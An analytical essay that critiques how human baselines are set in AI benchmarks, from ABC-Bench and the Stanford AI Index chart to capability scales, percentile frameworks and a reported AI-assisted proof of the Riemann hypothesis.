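A baseline set by the best person to attempt each task rises with the number of people who attempt it, even if they are no more skilled on average. If two people drawn at random from a profession attempt a task, the better one will on average be at the 67th percentile of that profession. With three people it is the 75th, and with nine the 90th. *TasteVal* had about three researchers per task if each attempted one, so its baseline is closer to a good researcher than to the best in the field.

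*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of practical biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, instead reports the average score of its experts. Each expert had a PhD in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and earned $200 for each task they finished, or $40 an hour if they used the full five hours.

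On a task that involved designing DNA fragments to be joined into a longer sequence, the 12 experts averaged 0.33 out of 1, while all eight AI models scored at least 0.70. But the experts' scores were oddly distributed. The published mean, standard error and percentile ranks fit together only if about seven experts scored zero or very close to it, four scored about 0.75 and one had a perfect score. Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert, but the median expert's score on this task was therefore almost zero.

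Under *TasteVal*'s rule, the human baseline on the same task would be 1.00 instead of 0.33. Claude Opus 4.6 would match it, and every other model would score lower. Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts, but the scoring excludes refusals. The choice of rule matters less on the other two tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview outscored every expert who took part.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the test format held their experts back. The experts had to write code to design DNA fragments, which biologists normally do with a dedicated tool or by hand, and several submissions contained coding errors. They suggest letting people use their usual tools, even if these differ from the AI's, and giving them feedback after their first task. They also point out that there is no agreed definition of an expert, and that different groups would score differently. They conclude, more cautiously,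 that AI can match or exceed many members of a group expected to do well. The results support this conclusion better than a claim about biologists in general, since a qualified biologist's score of zero probably has more to do with the format than with their knowledge of biology.

### Generalists or specialists

Microsoft's October 2026 study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis, compared it with generalist physicians, who may not have been experts in the right field. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, even though the physicians could consult reference materials.

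A generalist faced with a rare blood disorder is somewhere between a domain expert and a skilled non-expert. In GPQA, experts scored 31 points higher than skilled people from other fields who could use the web, which suggests how much that difference in expertise could matter. A haematologist would presumably do better than the generalist, and a hospital would normally call one in. Specialists are therefore the fairer comparison for a claim that AI diagnoses hard cases better than the medical profession can.

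Choosing specialists is difficult, though. A case is often hard because it's unclear which specialty it belongs to, so an organiser who assigns it to a haematologist reveals part of the answer. The haematologist would also do worse than a generalist on most of the other cases. A fairer test would let generalists refer a case to a specialist of their choice, with each referral using up time and money, as it does at work.

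Generalists are a reasonable baseline for the narrower question of whether AI could help the doctor who sees a patient first. The study's more typical emergency cases are better evidence on that than the journal's hardest ones. The AI's lead on the emergency cases was smaller but still large, at 80% to 47%.

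## The Stanford AI Index chart and attempts at a common human scale

The AI Index, a yearly survey of AI by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), includes a chart that compares AI with people on many benchmarks at once. The latest version, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. It shows each year's best AI score on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means that the best system scored 5% higher than people did. A single horizontal line at 100%, labelled "Human baseline", applies to all eleven benchmarks.

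### Who is behind the line

The line represents different people on different benchmarks. The chapter's appendix explains where the AI scores come from, but not where the human scores do. The chapter gives human baselines for GPQA Diamond, MMMU and OSWorld. For SuperGLUE, MMLU and MATH, the table below lists published human scores that the chart presumably uses. The last column shows how high a perfect AI score would appear on the chart.

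| Benchmark | Human baseline | Whose score it is | A perfect AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE: language tasks | 89.8 | Crowdworkers, mostly by majority vote | 111% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 89.8% | Nobody's: an estimate for experts | 111% |
| MATH: competition mathematics | Probably 90% | One Olympiad gold medallist, on 20 problems | 111% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 81.2% | Experts whose answers helped select the questions | 123% |
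| MMMU: college-level questions with images | 88.6% | The best human expert | 113% |
| OSWorld: tasks on a desktop computer | About 72% | Computer science students who did not know the software | About 138% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |

The MATH entry is an inference from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), where the best AI was 7.9 points ahead of people. That gap fits an AI score of 97.9% and the medallist's 90%. SQuAD 2.0 is also on the chart, and its published baseline comes from crowdworkers. The other three benchmarks are ImageNet and VQA, which are image tests, and AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. Neither the chart nor the appendix identifies whose scores set their human baselines. This matters for AIME because a top contestant would set a much higher baseline than a typical one.

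SuperGLUE and MMLU both have a human baseline of 89.8%, so a system that scores 90% on both appears at 100.2% for both on the AI Index chart. That score matches paid online workers on SuperGLUE but a hypothetical expert in every subject on MMLU. The MMLU paper estimates the expert's score using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where exam results were available and an educated guess where they were not. It also reports that crowdworkers scored 34.5%. If they were the baseline, a score of 90% on MMLU would appear at 261%, and the chart stops at 120%.

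The comparison also depends on which experts are used as the baseline. The best GPQA Diamond score for 2025 was 93%, which is 114.5% of the original experts' 81.2% but 133.4% of the 69.7% scored by the experts OpenAI recruited. Stanford HAI names OpenAI's o3, in late 2024, as the first model to outscore the experts, but OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that o1 did so, using the lower baseline.

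Stanford HAI raised the AI Index's human baseline for MMMU from 82.6% in the 2025 edition to 88.6% in the 2026 edition. The newer figure is the best expert's score, and the older one is presumably that of a more typical expert. The leading model in February 2026 scored 88.2%, which is just under the new baseline but 107% of the old one.

Stanford HAI stresses that AI agents still fail about one in three attempts on tests like OSWorld, but the students who provided OSWorld's human baseline failed more than one in four. People who used the software every day would probably have set a higher baseline.

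Dividing by the baseline also means that the lower the baseline, the higher a line can climb. A perfect system would reach about 138% on OSWorld but only 111% on MMLU, so heights above the human line are not comparable across benchmarks. A low value does not necessarily indicate any skill, since random guessing among GPQA Diamond's four options earns 31%. Counting errors also gives a different impression of the gap between models and humans. The model that scored 93% on GPQA Diamond is 14.5% above the original experts on this scale, but it made 63% fewer errors than they did.

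Time limits can change whether AI systems or humans score higher. RE-Bench, which is not on the chart, tests AI research skills. Stanford HAI reports that top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour time budget, but half as high with a 32-hour budget.

### What 100% means for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check each fix. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but the top score in the same chapter is 76.8%, and its timeline of new models gives 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The numbers differ because "close to 100%" is relative to the human baseline and is not the share of bugs fixed. The summary at the front of the full volume, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), describes the rise as reaching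 "near 100% of meeting the human baseline".

Stanford HAI does not state that baseline, but it can be estimated. If 77% is between 95% and 100% of the baseline, the baseline is between 77% and 81%. The 60% for 2024 then means that AI fixed 46% to 49% of the bugs. But the previous year's edition gave a 2024 score of 71.7%, which OpenAI had announced for o3 on the Verified version. For that score to be 60% of the baseline, the baseline would have to be 119.5%, which is impossible, so the two editions must have used different scores for 2024. With the older edition's score, AI was already at about 90% of the implied baseline in 2024, and most of the year's rise disappears.

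It is also unclear what a human baseline would be here. Human developers fixed all of these bugs, and the benchmark uses their fixes as its reference, so they in effect score 100%.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different human reference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports AI results as a percentage of that 68%. This is also a ratio, but a better-founded one, because the same maintainers judged both the AI and the human changes. With only 47 human fixes, though, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%.

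The AI scores in the comparison are uncertain too. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested showed signs of having seen some of the benchmark in training, such as reproducing human-written fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the models' tools, test environments and text limits.

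### What Stanford HAI says about the limits

Stanford HAI warns that the chart covers only tasks that suit structured scoring, which may leave out much of what real-world use requires. It says it assumes that companies report their scores accurately, although independent tests sometimes give lower ones. It also warns that models may have trained on the test questions, and that a system with a high score is not always useful.

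Stanford HAI also warns that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine benchmarks are invalid, but this is probably overstated. The axis of the accompanying chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. The share of faulty questions in a whole benchmark would usually be much lower.

These caveats all concern the AI scores or the questions, not the people whose performance sets the 100% line. But choosing different people would move some of the chart's lines further than several years of AI progress did.

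### Placing human groups on a capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaces the single human line with five human groups, placed on the same scale as AI models. It builds on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which takes a large table of benchmark scores and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. In simplified form, a model with capability *C* is expected to get this score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

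score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, and one that is one unit less capable scores 27%. The Policy Lab enters each human group into the table as if it were another model.

| Human group | Capability | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowdworkers on MMLU and ScienceQA; a general human score on TriviaQA |
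| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Skilled non-experts on GPQA Diamond; graduates on GSM8K; one PhD student on MATH; the OSWorld students |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Two groups on GPQA Diamond; the MMLU estimate |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams on FrontierMath; agreement between experts on a finance test |
| Top performer | 4.53 | The Olympiad medallist on MATH; a top player on GeoBench, a geography test |

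Gemini 2.5 Pro also has a capability of 2.54, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, has 2.81. The Policy Lab concludes that AI overtook domain experts on technical and scientific tests in 2025.

The Policy Lab acknowledges that the data are very thin. The "domain expert" category rests on one science test and an estimate that isn't based on scored answers. One of the two committee figures is the rate of agreement among experts, not a test score. The medallist's MATH result came from problems of all levels, but the table lists it under the hardest level, where the medallist might have done worse.

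At first, with all 38 benchmarks included, the method also produced the absurd result that average people ranked above domain experts. This happened because the groups took different tests, and the method estimates a test's difficulty from how much AI struggles with it. On SimpleBench, a common-sense test that has been hard for AI, nine ordinary people scored 83.7%, which the formula places 1.6 units above the test's difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, people with PhD-level training in other fields scored 21.9%, which it places 1.3 units below that test's difficulty. If the two tests were equally hard for AI, the ordinary people would come out 2.9 units ahead of the PhDs, even though the PhDs would presumably do at least as well on common sense.

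When the Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks whose difficulty clearly differs between humans and AI, the expected order returned. It also tried filling in missing scores with guesses, which moved most of the expert groups back above average people but still placed average people too high. A proper solution would be to give the same people both kinds of test.

Removing the awkward benchmarks is reasonable for a scale of technical skill, but it hides tasks that ordinary people do better than AI. For instance, Stanford HAI reports that people read about 90% of analog clocks correctly in one test, while the best model in March 2026 read 50.6% correctly.

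A reader of the Policy Lab's post objected that AI clearly hasn't passed average people or experts, since both are still employable, and that the names of the levels were confusing. The Policy Lab replied that "domain expert level" meant matching the accuracy of experts who took these tests with limited time, and that it had never claimed AI could replace experts at work.

The reply is a fair account of what was claimed, but it does not fully justify the name. No experts took MMLU to produce the 89.8% figure, so the description fits only the GPQA Diamond scores. "Above two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond" would be a more accurate label.

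### Ranking AI within the general population

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving every test to the same large sample of people, which would avoid the problem of mismatched tests. Their March 2026 framework divides thinking into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. An AI system would get a percentile for each faculty, relative to a sample representing adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tests would stay private and include tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, the kind the Policy Lab had to remove.

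The main advantage of percentile scores is that they give the human comparison a fixed meaning. Whatever the test, a system at the 75th percentile outscores three-quarters of a defined population, whereas 105% on the Stanford chart could mean beating crowdworkers or beating an estimate of human performance. Weaknesses also stay visible, because a high score in reasoning cannot make up for a low one in attention.

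If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but probably still well below half. A system that scored above the median on all ten would be more consistently capable than most of the people it was compared with.

A random sample of adults provides little information about experts. If one adult in 1,000 is a trained chemist, a sample of 1,000 adults would contain one chemist on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. An AI system could outscore 99% of the sample on chemistry problems and still do worse than every trained chemist. Percentiles also don't show the size of a lead, since a small gain in score can move a system past many people if their scores are close together.

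Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample would cover the full range of human ability, and they don't intend their tests to replace trials of AI in the job it will do. The framework has no results yet, and the profiles they show are hypothetical. They also find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

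For comparing AI with people in general, this is still a better design than the Stanford chart or the Policy Lab's scale. Testing experts on the same questions as the general sample would also show where their scores fall within that sample's distribution.

### A problem that nobody had solved

The Policy Lab wrote in 2026 that elite individual performance "remains out of reach for now". It forecast that AI would reach the lab's top-performer level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Its examples of the hardest tests were GSO-Bench, which requires making software run faster, and FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take experienced mathematicians hours or days.

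According to Stanford HAI, the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, was 31.3% at the end of 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared the tier saturated.

The human score for FrontierMath in the Policy Lab's table is 35%. It is the combined result of teams made up of forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists, who worked for four and a half hours with internet access. Dividing the AI score of 97.6% by 35% would put AI at 279% on a Stanford-style chart. That ratio would mean very little, because the teams never saw the revised Tier 4 and had only an afternoon for problems that can take days.

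The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is much stronger evidence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

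The whole profession's record on this problem is known, so researchers don't need to recruit a sample of mathematicians to measure human performance. Mathematicians had 167 years, any tools they liked and, since 2000, the offer of a million-dollar prize, but none had proved it. The usual doubts about a human baseline, such as too little time, poor pay or the wrong specialists, don't apply. The proof also doesn't depend on a reference answer that might be wrong.

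This reasoning works best for famous problems, since an obscure one may be open only because few people have tried it. Alpöge also worked with AI on the proof, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof does not strictly test the Policy Lab's forecast, which is about an average over many benchmarks. But elite performance in mathematics is now within reach for AI working with a mathematician. A single proof is not enough to estimate how often AI would succeed on problems that leading mathematicians can solve. Measuring that would require a sample of such problems and mathematicians willing to attempt them.
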